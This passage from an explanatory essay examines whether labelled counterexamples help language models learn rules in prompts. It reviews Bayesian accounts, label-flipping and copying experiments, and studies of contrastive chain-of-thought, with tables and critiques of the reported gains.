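Winston called the scenes in steps 2 and 3 near misses. They make the program's description stricter, while further correct examples make it more general. The program can learn something specific from each near miss because the scene differs from the description in only one way. If the uprights were touching and the top block was also on the floor, the program could not determine which change had disqualified the scene. For the same reason, a counterexample in a prompt should break only one rule.

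Winston's program had an explicit step that turned a difference into a requirement, and nobody has built such a step into a language model. Winston's teacher also knew how the program described a scene. McLure, Friedman and Forbus, in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, point out that early work of this kind depended on hand-picked examples from a teacher who understood the learner's internal representations. A prompt writer can pick examples by hand but does not know how the model represents them. The writer sees [4] as [4,5] with a common item missing, but the model might represent it as a shorter list or as a list without a 5.

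### The same argument as a calculation

Bayesian inference expresses the near-miss argument in numbers. A learner starts with a degree of belief in each possible rule, then shifts belief towards the rules that make the observed examples more probable.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something equivalent when they use demonstrations. To predict the next word of a document during training, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues call this hidden structure a concept. Given a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", the model infers the concept and continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their notation:

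$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. With *n* demonstrations, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one is proportional to exp(*n* · *r*), where *r* is the average log ratio of the demonstrations' probability under the rival to their probability under the true concept. If *r* stays negative, the rival's weight shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. If both concepts make the demonstrations equally probable, *r* is zero and adding more of the same demonstrations doesn't change the relative weight.

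Xie and colleagues prove that the model ends up making the best possible prediction if the true concept is "distinguishable". A concept is distinguishable if the difference between its predictions and those of every rival concept, added up over the tokens of a demonstration, exceeds an error term. This error arises because a prompt jumps between unrelated examples, unlike an ordinary document.

For the list task, suppose a learner gives a probability of 0.6 to the rule "some common items suffice" and 0.4 to "all common items are required". These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are invented. Seeing [4] labelled as wrong has a probability of 0.05 under the loose rule and 0.95 under the full one. The 0.05 allows for occasional labelling mistakes. Belief in the full rule becomes:

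$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.38}{0.41} \approx 0.93$$

The table compares this with other demonstrations, each starting from the same belief of 0.4.

| Demonstration | Probability if some suffice | Probability if all are required | Belief in the full rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,5], labelled correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| [4], labelled wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
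| [4,9], labelled wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| [4], taken as correct because the label has no effect | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The output [4,9] gives no information about omissions because 9 is in only one of the lists, so both rules predict the label "wrong". If the label has no effect on the model, as in the last row, the counterexample is evidence for the loose rule, and belief in the full rule falls from 0.40 to 0.03. A label that works 80% of the time would raise that belief to only about 0.69, and one that works half the time would leave it at 0.40.

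The first row somewhat understates how much correct examples help, because it assumes that the author would show the complete list under either rule. If the loose rule were in force, the author might show [4], [5] or [4,5] equally often, so [4,5] would have a probability of one third under that rule and 1 under the full one. One correct example would then raise belief in the full rule to 0.67, two to 0.86 and three to 0.95. Three correct examples would therefore raise it slightly more than one counterexample does, without showing the model anything broken. A counterexample is most useful when the correct examples leave the rule ambiguous, for example because all of them use lists with only one item in common.

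Real models may not do this kind of Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues assume that one concept generates all the examples in a prompt, and a prompt with deliberate errors does not obviously fit that assumption. It might fit if the model had learned "a mistake followed by its correction" as a single concept, perhaps from textbooks and marked homework. Their theory and small artificial dataset do not test this. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning and describes several later variants.

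Researchers disagree about whether the process is Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, the property means that a learner's predictions should not drift in a foreseeable direction as it adds examples it generated itself. The paper also cites work that reaches the opposite conclusion. The Bayesian calculation is therefore a guide to what a set of examples supports, and only experiments can show how closely a particular model follows it.

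### Evidence that models copy

A model can also use a demonstration as a sample of what comes next. On this account, a prompt containing [4] makes the model more likely to produce [4] or lists with something missing. The main evidence comes from experiments with wrong labels in classification prompts. Many of these experiments used models now several generations old, and none of the prompts told the model that the labels were wrong. The experiments therefore measure how strongly unmarked errors influence a model, and a warning might weaken that influence.

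#### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in 16 demonstrations with random labels. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, using two ways of scoring answers for each model. Performance usually fell by no more than five percentage points. The average fall was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions.

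Other changes mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the layout.

This complicates any experiment with counterexamples, because a broken output also shows the layout. Even when [4] is the wrong answer, it shows that answers are lists of numbers in square brackets. A mixed prompt could therefore beat a prompt with no demonstrations even if the model learned nothing from the errors.

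Random labels are also only partly wrong, since about half of them are correct when there are only two possible labels. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the classification performance of one model, GPT-J, fell by nearly 10%, though it still did better than with no demonstrations.

#### Flipped labels

Consistently wrong labels had a much larger effect on some models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They gave each model 16 demonstrations per label but scored its answers against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so in tasks with two labels it gave the flipped answer more than three quarters of the time. Small models barely changed, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models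 fell no lower than chance.

The result suggests that a contrast could help or harm. The larger models could learn a new relation between inputs and outputs from the prompt, an ability a model also needs in order to learn from a contrast. The same ability made them follow errors that smaller models had largely ignored.

A model's resistance to wrong examples depends on its training as well as its size. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM, the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, never did worse than guessing. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning made the models rely more on the labels' ordinary meanings. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), further fine-tuning with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

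Later work found that flipped labels can also harm small models' accuracy. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classified film reviews with 92.5% accuracy when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. On sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Flipped demonstrations helped on one task, recognising duplicate questions, where the model scored 40.6% with no demonstrations and 71.6% with eight flipped ones, perhaps because they showed it the format.

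An accuracy of 47.4% with two labels is close to guessing, so the model had neither kept the usual meaning nor adopted the flipped one. Tasks with more labels show whether it was copying the wrong demonstrations or was confused. On news articles with four possible topics, it was wrong 56.1% of the time. The topic favoured by the wrong demonstrations received 20.8% of the answers, slightly more than the 18.7% it would have received if the errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong topics, so most of the harm there looks like confusion. The paper emphasises that its "semantic override rate" is zero, but the rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its replacement.

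#### Copying inside the model

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the source of these errors inside models. In demonstrations from 14 classification datasets, they gave all inputs of a given class the same wrong label. When there were more than two labels, they could measure how often a model chose the wrong label that the demonstrations implied. For GPT-J, this measure doubled over 40 demonstrations. The model was copying the demonstrated labels, since a model that had only become less accurate would have spread its errors over all the labels.

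Halawi and colleagues converted the intermediate results at each layer of a language model into answers to see what the model would have predicted at that point. In the early layers, the predictions were about equally accurate whether the demonstrations were correct or incorrect. In GPT-J, accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, correct demonstrations improved the answers and incorrect ones made them worse. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better results than running the whole model when the demonstrations were incorrect.

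They traced much of the effect to attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier parts of the text. Some heads in the later layers attended to the labels of similar earlier inputs and made those labels more likely. For example, after demonstrations that labelled vegetables as "sport", one head attended to "sport" when the new input was "beet". Removing five such heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations by an average of 38.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the demonstrations were correct.

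This is direct evidence of a copying mechanism, but most of the gap remained after the five heads were removed. In a larger model, GPT-NeoX, removing all the late attention heads did not improve accuracy with wrong labels. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 12 points lower when half the labels were wrong than when all were correct, and 28 points lower when all were wrong. The half-wrong condition is the closest of these to a prompt that mixes correct examples with counterexamples, although nothing in it marked which labels were wrong.

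Marking the errors may not remove the problem. The models Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested did worse even when the prompt gave the true label after each wrong one, although the changed task may explain part of the drop in performance.

### Where the wrong answer should stand

A wrong answer's influence may depend on its position. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models school mathematics problems with worked solutions in which the steps were correct but the final line stated a wrong answer. A model would correct that line if it relied on the steps and repeat it if it relied on the stated answer.

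Most of the smaller models repeated the wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 3B did so in 63% of cases, and three models with about seven billion parameters did so in 98% to 100%. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and 1% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Part of this decline with size comes from a difference in wording, because Garcia used a more forceful wrong ending for some of the smaller models. With the plainer ending, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the wrong answer in 59% of cases instead of 100%.

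Garcia also varied the reasoning and the final line separately. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 3B, with 300 problems in each condition:

| Reasoning | Final line | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% |

The final line mattered far more than the reasoning, even though the model could use the steps. In a related test, it solved 58% of the problems when it saw the steps without the final line, and 6% when it saw only the question.

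The wrong answer's position accounted for much of the effect. When Garcia moved the answer from the last line to a line of context before the question, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated it in 2% of cases instead of 59%, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 94%.

For a mixed prompt, this suggests putting the wrong output first, then any explanation of the error, and the correct output last. The appointment reminders and the list prompt both follow this order. Ending with a counterexample would put a wrong answer right before the new question, which seems an unnecessary risk.

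This advice is an extrapolation, because Garcia's wrong answers were to the question the model was answering, while a counterexample belongs to a different question. Every demonstration also comes before the new question, where Garcia's wrong answers had little effect. A mixed prompt might therefore do less harm than Garcia measured for the final line. But it can also repeat the same kind of error several times, which Garcia's single line did not. The order is easy to change, so it is worth getting right even if the benefit is small, as it may well be for large models.

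The experiment also suggests that, in a counterexample with reasoning, a model may miss an error hidden in an earlier step if it gives most weight to the stated answer. An explanation that names the faulty step would at least give the model another way to find the error.

### Wrong examples in fine-tuning

Two studies of fine-tuning on wrong examples seem to contradict each other. In one, the models reproduced the errors despite explicit warnings. In the other, a few hundred wrong answers improved accuracy far more than thousands of correct ones did.

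The warnings come from *Learning from Negative Examples*, the single-author study of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, in which they lowered the rate of insecure code only from 83.3% to 76.7%. Prose descriptions of security flaws, without code, raised the rate from its original 16.7% to 33.3%, and training on additional secure code lowered it to 10%. Most of the increase in insecure code therefore came from seeing the insecure code itself.

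The study looked for a cause in a different model, Gemma 2 2B, using a method that separates the model's internal activity into features. One feature associated with running code had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model produced insecure code, with or without a warning, and less than 20 when it produced secure code. The study's explanation is that the model represents warning about something and doing it in nearly the same way.

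The experiment was small. The rates of insecure code after each kind of training are all multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be with 30 outputs per condition. If that was the sample size, 76.7% and 83.3% differ by two outputs, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit from the warnings. It does show that the warnings did not keep the rate near its original level.

The improvement comes from Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*. They trained two versions of the same model, one on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and one on wrong answers. Each version gave a log-likelihood, a measure of how probable it found an answer. The final score was the difference between them:

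score = (log-likelihood from the version trained on correct answers) − (log-likelihood from the version trained on wrong answers)

One of their questions asks what a flower can become, and the choices include "a fruit" and "a leaf". Suppose that the version trained on correct answers gives −1.0 to "a fruit" and −0.9 to "a leaf", so on its own it would choose the leaf. The version trained on wrong answers gives −1.6 and −0.5. The scores are then 0.6 for the fruit and −0.4 for the leaf, so the combined system chooses correctly. These invented values show how a model good at producing mistakes can help identify them.

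On ARC, a collection of school science questions, Mistral 7B scored 60.0% before fine-tuning, 66.3% after training on correct answers and 81.2% with the combined score. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Plausible wrong answers to the same question worked best, which Hamdan and Yuret connect to Winston's near misses. Even unrelated text used as the wrong answer brought accuracy to about 70%.

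The two studies are more consistent than their headline results suggest, since in both, a model trained on wrong outputs became more likely to produce them. Hamdan and Yuret benefited because their formula subtracted that tendency from the score. The insecure-code experiment had only a written warning, which the model learned as part of the text to reproduce.

The insecure-code result doesn't carry over directly to prompts, even though a prompt has no subtraction either. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict every token of its training text, including the insecure code. A prompt only gives the model the wrong output as context, often with the correct version beside it, and the model may already have learned in earlier training how people use the word "wrong". Hamdan and Yuret's gain doesn't carry over to prompts either, because their method chooses between given answers and can't easily generate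 new ones.

### How to tell rule learning from copying

Rule learning and copying should lead to different errors, so an experiment can distinguish them without access to the model's internals. For the list task, the useful measure is the share of outputs that leave out a common item. The predictions below assume the demonstrations come before questions about new lists.

| Change to the prompt | If the model learns the rule | If the model copies |
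|---|---|---|
| Add labelled counterexamples to a positive-only prompt | Omissions fall | Omissions rise |
| Keep the same outputs but remove the word "wrong" | The benefit disappears or reverses | Little changes |
| Swap the labels, so that [4] is correct and [4,5] is wrong | Omissions rise sharply | Little changes |
| Move the wrong output after the correct one | Little changes | Omissions may rise |

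If the labels are swapped, a written instruction to return all common items would contradict them, and the results with Flan-PaLM suggest that some models would follow the ordinary meaning of the task even without that instruction. An arbitrary rule, such as a made-up format for reference numbers, would make a cleaner test because the model would have no prior bias toward either version.

If omissions stay level while other errors, such as duplicates and miscopied numbers, increase, the counterexamples have probably confused or distracted the model. Halawi and colleagues likewise counted the particular wrong label that the demonstrations implied, instead of counting all errors together.

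A fall in omissions could still come from a shortcut. A model that had seen [4] labelled as wrong might simply avoid one-item lists or add extra numbers. Testing it on input lists that share exactly one item would reveal this. For [2,6,7] and [3,6,8], the correct output is [6], and a model that had learned only to write longer lists would get it wrong. The author can also delete the last common item in every counterexample and then test whether the model stops leaving out the first one. If it does, it has learned something more general than the error it saw.

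In models with public weights, researchers could also remove the attention heads that attend to the broken outputs. If omissions then fell while performance with correct examples stayed the same, the model had probably been copying the omissions through those heads. If omissions rose instead, the model had been using the broken outputs to avoid the error.

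## Experiments on reasoning problems

Most tests of labelled wrong answers in prompts use school mathematics, because a program can easily check the final number against an answer key. But this check doesn't show which mistakes the model made. A model can make the error shown in a counterexample and still reach the right number, or avoid that error and go wrong somewhere else. Almost all the evidence on reasoning is therefore about accuracy rather than how often models make the error shown in the counterexample.

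### Contrastive chain of thought

In 2023, Chia and colleagues proposed contrastive chain of thought, in which each demonstration has a question, a correct explanation and a wrong one. A program makes the wrong explanation from the correct one:

1. An entity recogniser, which is a model that finds names and quantities in text, marks the numbers, equations and people in the correct explanation.
2. The program shuffles these items among their positions and leaves the rest of the wording alone.

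In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The correct explanation has three steps: 3 × 2 = 6 pages, 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week, and 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. The shuffled version keeps these correct calculations but reorders them, so it falsely states that James writes 12 × 52 = 624 pages to each friend a week, 3 × 2 = 6 pages a week in total, and 6 × 2 = 12 pages a year.

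Chia and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with four demonstrations on five sets of mathematics questions and two sets of factual questions, Bamboogle and StrategyQA. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The demonstrations in the plain prompt include answers but no reasoning.

| Dataset | Questions | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 27.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
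| AQuA | 254 | 29.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 500 | 11.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| SVAMP | 500 | 69.3 | 67.2 | 81.6 |
| ASDiv | 500 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 12.0 | 40.8 | 56.8 |
| StrategyQA | 500 | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The contrastive prompt had the highest score on every dataset. If counterexamples work by showing a model what to avoid, though, the kind of error should matter, and an earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that it hardly did. Before settling on shuffling, Chia and colleagues compared five kinds of wrong explanation:

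| Wrong explanation added | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chain of thought) | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| Contains a logical mistake | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Numbers or names in the wrong places | 79.6 | 53.6 |
| Statements in the wrong order | 78.8 | 52.8 |
| Numbers or names unrelated to the question | 79.8 | 48.8 |
| Text about something else | 80.2 | 49.6 |

All five kinds of wrong explanation helped. For a question about how many chocolates two sisters have left, the off-topic explanation describes a woman called Patricia who is growing her hair so she can donate some of it. This kind of text produced the highest score on GSM8K, although it is hard to see what arithmetic error it could teach a model to avoid. The explanations with a logical mistake, which most resemble a proper counterexample, produced the smallest gain on both datasets. In the chocolate example, four of the five wrong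 explanations end with the right answer, 39.

The gain was therefore not specific to the error shown. It could have come from the extra text, the layout or a passage being labelled as wrong. Shuffling also tends to break several steps at once, and models probably don't often make such errors by themselves, so a counterexample with results in an impossible order may prevent very few mistakes.

#### How much of the gain was real

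Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so chance has a large effect on its scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 51 correctly with ordinary chain of thought and 71 with the contrastive prompt. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 4.4 percentage points for each score and 6.2 for the difference between them. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gain runs from about 4 to 28 points. The true interval is probably narrower because both prompts were tested on the same questions, but calculating it would require the results for each question. The gain is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is very uncertain. The logical mistakes added only six correct answers on Bamboogle, which is less than one standard error. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives an interval of about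 4 to 15 points for the 9.8-point gain.

The baseline is a bigger problem than sampling error. On SVAMP, ASDiv and StrategyQA, ordinary chain of thought scored below the plain prompt, so part of the contrastive prompt's reported gain over chain of thought only recovered that loss. On ASDiv, the contrastive prompt beat chain of thought by 13.6 points but the plain prompt by only 8.6.

Other researchers got better results from ordinary chain of thought with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Yao (2024), in *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, measured 81.0% on SVAMP with correct demonstrations only, almost the same as the contrastive prompt's 81.6%. On GSM8K, Yao's baseline was 71.1%, compared with 76.4% in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) and 81.0% in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024). The studies used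 different demonstrations and, in some cases, different versions of the model, but the GSM8K baselines still range over nearly 12 points, which is more than the contrastive prompt gained.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the GSM8K result. Simple improvements to the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text changed the scores by more than 10 points. With the better code, the contrastive prompt did about as well as ordinary chain of thought, or worse. They had a competing method to promote, but their explanation is plausible. A program that takes the last number in each response as the answer, for example, would read 74 from "39 of the 74 chocolates are left" and mark the correct answer, 39, as wrong. A prompt that led the model to finish with the bare answer would then seem to improve its arithmetic. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly reports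 that, after an evaluation problem was corrected, the main effect of correct demonstrations on recent strong models was to align the format of the output.

Chia and colleagues did not control for length either. Each of their demonstrations had two explanations instead of one, but they did not test a prompt with twice as many correct demonstrations. Their experiment is best read as an early proposal whose main result has not held up well.

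### Real mistakes from weaker models

Alazraki and colleagues used more natural errors. They had three older or smaller Llama models answer training questions and kept the first eight responses with a wrong final number. Each demonstration showed one of these wrong answers followed by the correct one. In a second version, GPT-4 added an explanation of the error. They compared both versions with ordinary chain of thought on seven models and four mathematics datasets: GSM8K, ASDiv, AQuA and PRM800K, which contains competition problems.

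The models solved new problems, judged whether answers were right, and corrected wrong answers. On PRM800K, they also judged single steps of reasoning. This gave 13 combinations of dataset and task for each model, or 91 comparisons in total. Pairs without explanations beat chain of thought in 85% of the comparisons and beat pairs with explanations in 88%.

These percentages give a 0.2-point win the same weight as a 10-point win, and most of them concern tasks in which the model has to deal with a wrong answer. Pairs without explanations raised accuracy over chain of thought by an average of 4.4 points when the model had to correct an answer and 1.6 points when it had to solve a new problem. The pairs did better in 22 of the 28 comparisons on new problems, with a median gain of 1.25 points. Two gains of more than 10 points, both on GSM8K with versions of Command R+, account for nearly half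 of the total gain on new problems.

Most of those two gains disappeared when Alazraki and colleagues controlled for length by using 14 correct demonstrations instead of eight. The table shows the percentage of new GSM8K problems that six of the models solved.

| Model | 8 correct | 14 correct | 8 pairs, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 63.1 | 64.3 | 60.5 |
| Command R, refreshed | 78.9 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
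| Command R+ | 69.7 | 77.2 | 79.9 |
| Command R+, refreshed | 75.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| WizardLM | 91.3 | 92.0 | 91.5 |

For these six models, the pairs scored an average of 4.0 points higher than eight correct demonstrations but only 0.4 higher than fourteen. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the wrong answers caused the improvement, since the pairs also beat the longer prompt of fourteen in over 80% of all comparisons. That conclusion is reasonable for judging and correcting answers, but on new GSM8K problems the fourteen correct demonstrations did almost as well as the pairs. On PRM800K, the pairs led the longer prompt by more, an average of 2.0 points over all seven models, partly because the extra correct demonstrations lowered some scores.

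When Command R was prompted with pairs of correct and broken examples, its accuracy at correcting wrong GSM8K answers rose from 17.2% to 31.1%, but its accuracy on new problems fell by 2.6 points on GSM8K, 7.5 on ASDiv and 2.8 on AQuA. The drop is consistent with the idea that models copy what they see in a prompt, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the new errors resembled the ones in the demonstrations.

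Alazraki and colleagues also asked whether models had understood the errors. Four annotators, who didn't know which prompt had produced which text, rated 300 explanations that models had written while judging GSM8K answers. On a scale from 0 (poor) to 2 (good), the averages were:

- 0.68 after ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations
- 1.01 after pairs with explanations
- 0.98 after pairs without explanations

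One answer to a question about fish in two aquariums defined a variable for the number of fish and then stopped. After chain-of-thought demonstrations, a model called this answer correct and invented a result of 14 fish. After either kind of pair, it pointed out that the answer never gave a number. Showing models wrong answers beside right ones evidently helped them describe what was wrong with an answer, but the small gains on new problems suggest that being able to describe an error does not automatically help a model avoid it.

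### Whether explaining the error helps

Alazraki and colleagues found that models scored an average of 1.9 points lower on new problems when the example pairs included explanations. Cui and colleagues found that models scored higher with explanations.

Cui and colleagues began their experiment with a theoretical result about a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In their model, each demonstration has an input *x*, an intermediate result *z* and a final answer *y*, where *z* is a weighted sum of the inputs and *y* is *z* plus random noise. They calculated how much random errors in one part of every demonstration worsen the prediction for a new input. The extra loss from errors in *y* soon becomes negligible as the number of demonstrations grows, but part of the extra loss from errors in *x* or *z* remains however many demonstrations there are. They concluded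 that prompts should draw attention to mistakes in the intermediate steps.

The errors in the theory are random and unmarked, unlike those in a labelled wrong solution. Unmarked errors in reasoning can also harm real models. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes prompts whose demonstrations had wrong reasoning but correct final answers. On GSM8K and a set of questions about dates, accuracy fell as the number of these demonstrations grew, and had halved with 40 of them. Garcia found that a wrong final line did far more damage than wrong reasoning, but did not put the errors in demonstrations.

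For their own prompts, Cui and colleagues wrote wrong solutions by hand, labelled them as wrong, explained the error and then gave the correct solution. They tested four models on GSM8K and four other reasoning tasks. Scores rose in 17 of the 20 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in one, with an average gain of 2.3 points. GPT-4o-mini, which had less room to improve, gained an average of 1.0 points. More recent models may not need demonstrations at all. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that even correct demonstrations can lower the scores of models trained to reason.

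To test the explanations, Cui and colleagues removed them from the prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Task | Correct solutions only | With wrong solutions | With wrong solutions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 68.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 56.5 | 57.6 | 61.2 |
| Dates | 82.3 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 81.3 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
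| GSM8K | 81.0 | 82.9 | 83.4 |

On average, the wrong solutions added 1.0 point and the explanations added about 1.9 more. The disagreement with Alazraki and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they tested only mathematics. On GSM8K, the one dataset that both studies used, the explanations added just half a point in Cui and colleagues' experiments. The larger gains came from tasks about dates and swapped objects, where a wrong solution can look very much like the right one and an explanation may be needed to locate the error.

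The source of the explanations may also matter. Alazraki and colleagues used explanations written by GPT-4, while Cui and colleagues wrote their own. The human-written explanation in Cui and colleagues' printed example contains mistakes. The example asks for the date one year before a woman's fifth monthly visit to a bookstore, which she began visiting in October 2009. The explanation of the error says that the fifth visit came five months after October and puts it in February 2009, but it came four months after, in February 2010.

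Neither study settles whether to include explanations. Cui and colleagues tested them on one model, and the choice of example questions had at least as large an effect as adding wrong solutions. On the penguin task, adding wrong solutions and explanations raised DeepSeek 67B's score from 74.0% to 80.1%, or nine more correct answers out of 146. In another experiment on the same task, the model scored 81.5% with different example questions and only correct solutions.

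That second experiment also compared handwritten errors with errors made by a language model. DeepSeek scored 82.9% with handwritten errors and 88.4% with model-made ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini Pro also scored higher with model-made errors, while GPT-4o-mini scored 99.3% with every prompt. This is some evidence for using mistakes that models make, though it comes from a single small dataset.

### Turning mistakes into written advice

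If the explanation is the useful part of a counterexample, a prompt could keep the lesson and leave out the wrong answer. This is the idea behind LEAP, or Learning Principles, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It starts with a few questions, usually three, that have correct solutions:

1. The model answers each question 15 times without demonstrations, with some randomness so that the answers vary.
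2. A program keeps the answers that don't match the correct one.
3. The model compares each wrong answer with the correct solution and writes a principle for avoiding the error.
4. In one version of the method, the model condenses these principles into about five general ones.
5. The final prompt contains the principles and the original correct demonstrations, but none of the wrong answers.

In one case, the model calculated the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3 as 2 instead of −2. The resulting principle was to calculate powers of the base accurately, and it included the definition of a logarithm. With this principle in the prompt, the model solved another logarithm problem that it had got wrong before.

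The gains in mathematics were small. The better of the two versions raised GPT-4 from 93.6% to 94.2% on GSM8K and from 63.5% to 64.5% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Claude 2 did slightly worse with both versions on GSM8K, and Gemini Pro did worse with both on MATH. The largest gain was on DROP, a set of questions that require calculations from a passage of text, where GPT-4 rose from 72.1% to 79.6%. The newer GPT-4 Turbo, which started at 83.4% on DROP, gained only 0.2 points with the specific principles and lost 3.4 with the general ones.

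Zhang and colleagues also report that at least one of the two versions of LEAP beat ordinary chain of thought in 37 of 42 combinations of model and task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This count favours LEAP, because it gets two chances in each comparison. If all three prompts were equally good and their scores varied at random, at least one version would win about 28 times. Both versions won in 24 cases, compared with the 14 expected by chance. LEAP probably helped, but Zhang and colleagues had picked these tasks because they showed the most meaningful differences between the prompts.

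With LEAP, Llama 2 70B's GSM8K score fell from 52.5% to 50.6% using specific principles and to 47.0% using general ones. Principles written by GPT-4 did not help either. According to Zhang and colleagues, the open models they tried could write useful principles but did not follow them.

People can also write advice about errors for a prompt that contains no demonstrations. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, read 583 failed attempts by Llama 3.3 70B at MATH problems and sorted the errors into 21 classes. They then wrote a prompt with five questions, covering eight of the classes, for the model to consider at each step. One question was whether it had extracted all the conditions from the text. The table gives the average number of wrong answers to 4,300 problems.

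| Instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 1,111 | 692 | 2,058 |
| Also "pay particular attention" | 1,105 | 596 | 2,068 |
| Also check logic and understanding in general | 1,102 | 474 | 2,067 |
| Also consider the five specific questions | 1,079 | 443 | 2,022 |

The specific questions worked best for all three models. They reduced errors by only about 3% for Llama but 36% for Qwen, and Qwen also got most of that improvement from the general checks. The comparison slightly favors the specific questions, since most of the 583 failures that inspired them were on problems that were also in the test. Compared with the plain instruction, the five questions raised accuracy by about 0.8 points for Llama and Gemma and 5.8 for Qwen. Counterexamples raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points in Alazraki and colleagues' experiments and 2.3 in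 Cui and colleagues', but the models and most of the problems were different, so these figures do not show which approach works better. None of the contrastive experiments on reasoning compared counterexamples with an instruction of this kind.

### Asking the model for a wrong answer

Yao tried adding the sentence "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer." to the prompt after the question. Once the model had written both answers, Yao prompted it again for the correct one. This method needs no demonstrations or error analysis.

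On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 88.8%. However, the baseline asked GPT-4 for the answer straight away, without any reasoning, and other ways of getting it to write more did nearly as well or better:

| Sentence added to the question | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the answer requested at once | 35.9 | 41.3 |
| "Let's give a correct answer." | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer." | 88.8 | 62.2 |
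| "Let's think step by step." | 90.9 | 70.1 |

Asking only for a correct answer accounts for 40 of the 53 points gained on GSM8K. Also asking for a wrong answer added the other 13 but lowered the AQuA score by 9.5 points. In Yao's printed examples, GPT-4 writes the correct answer first. Because a language model writes from left to right, the wrong answer cannot have helped it work out the correct one. It could still affect the final choice between them. Asking for a wrong answer probably helped mainly by encouraging GPT-4 to show its working.

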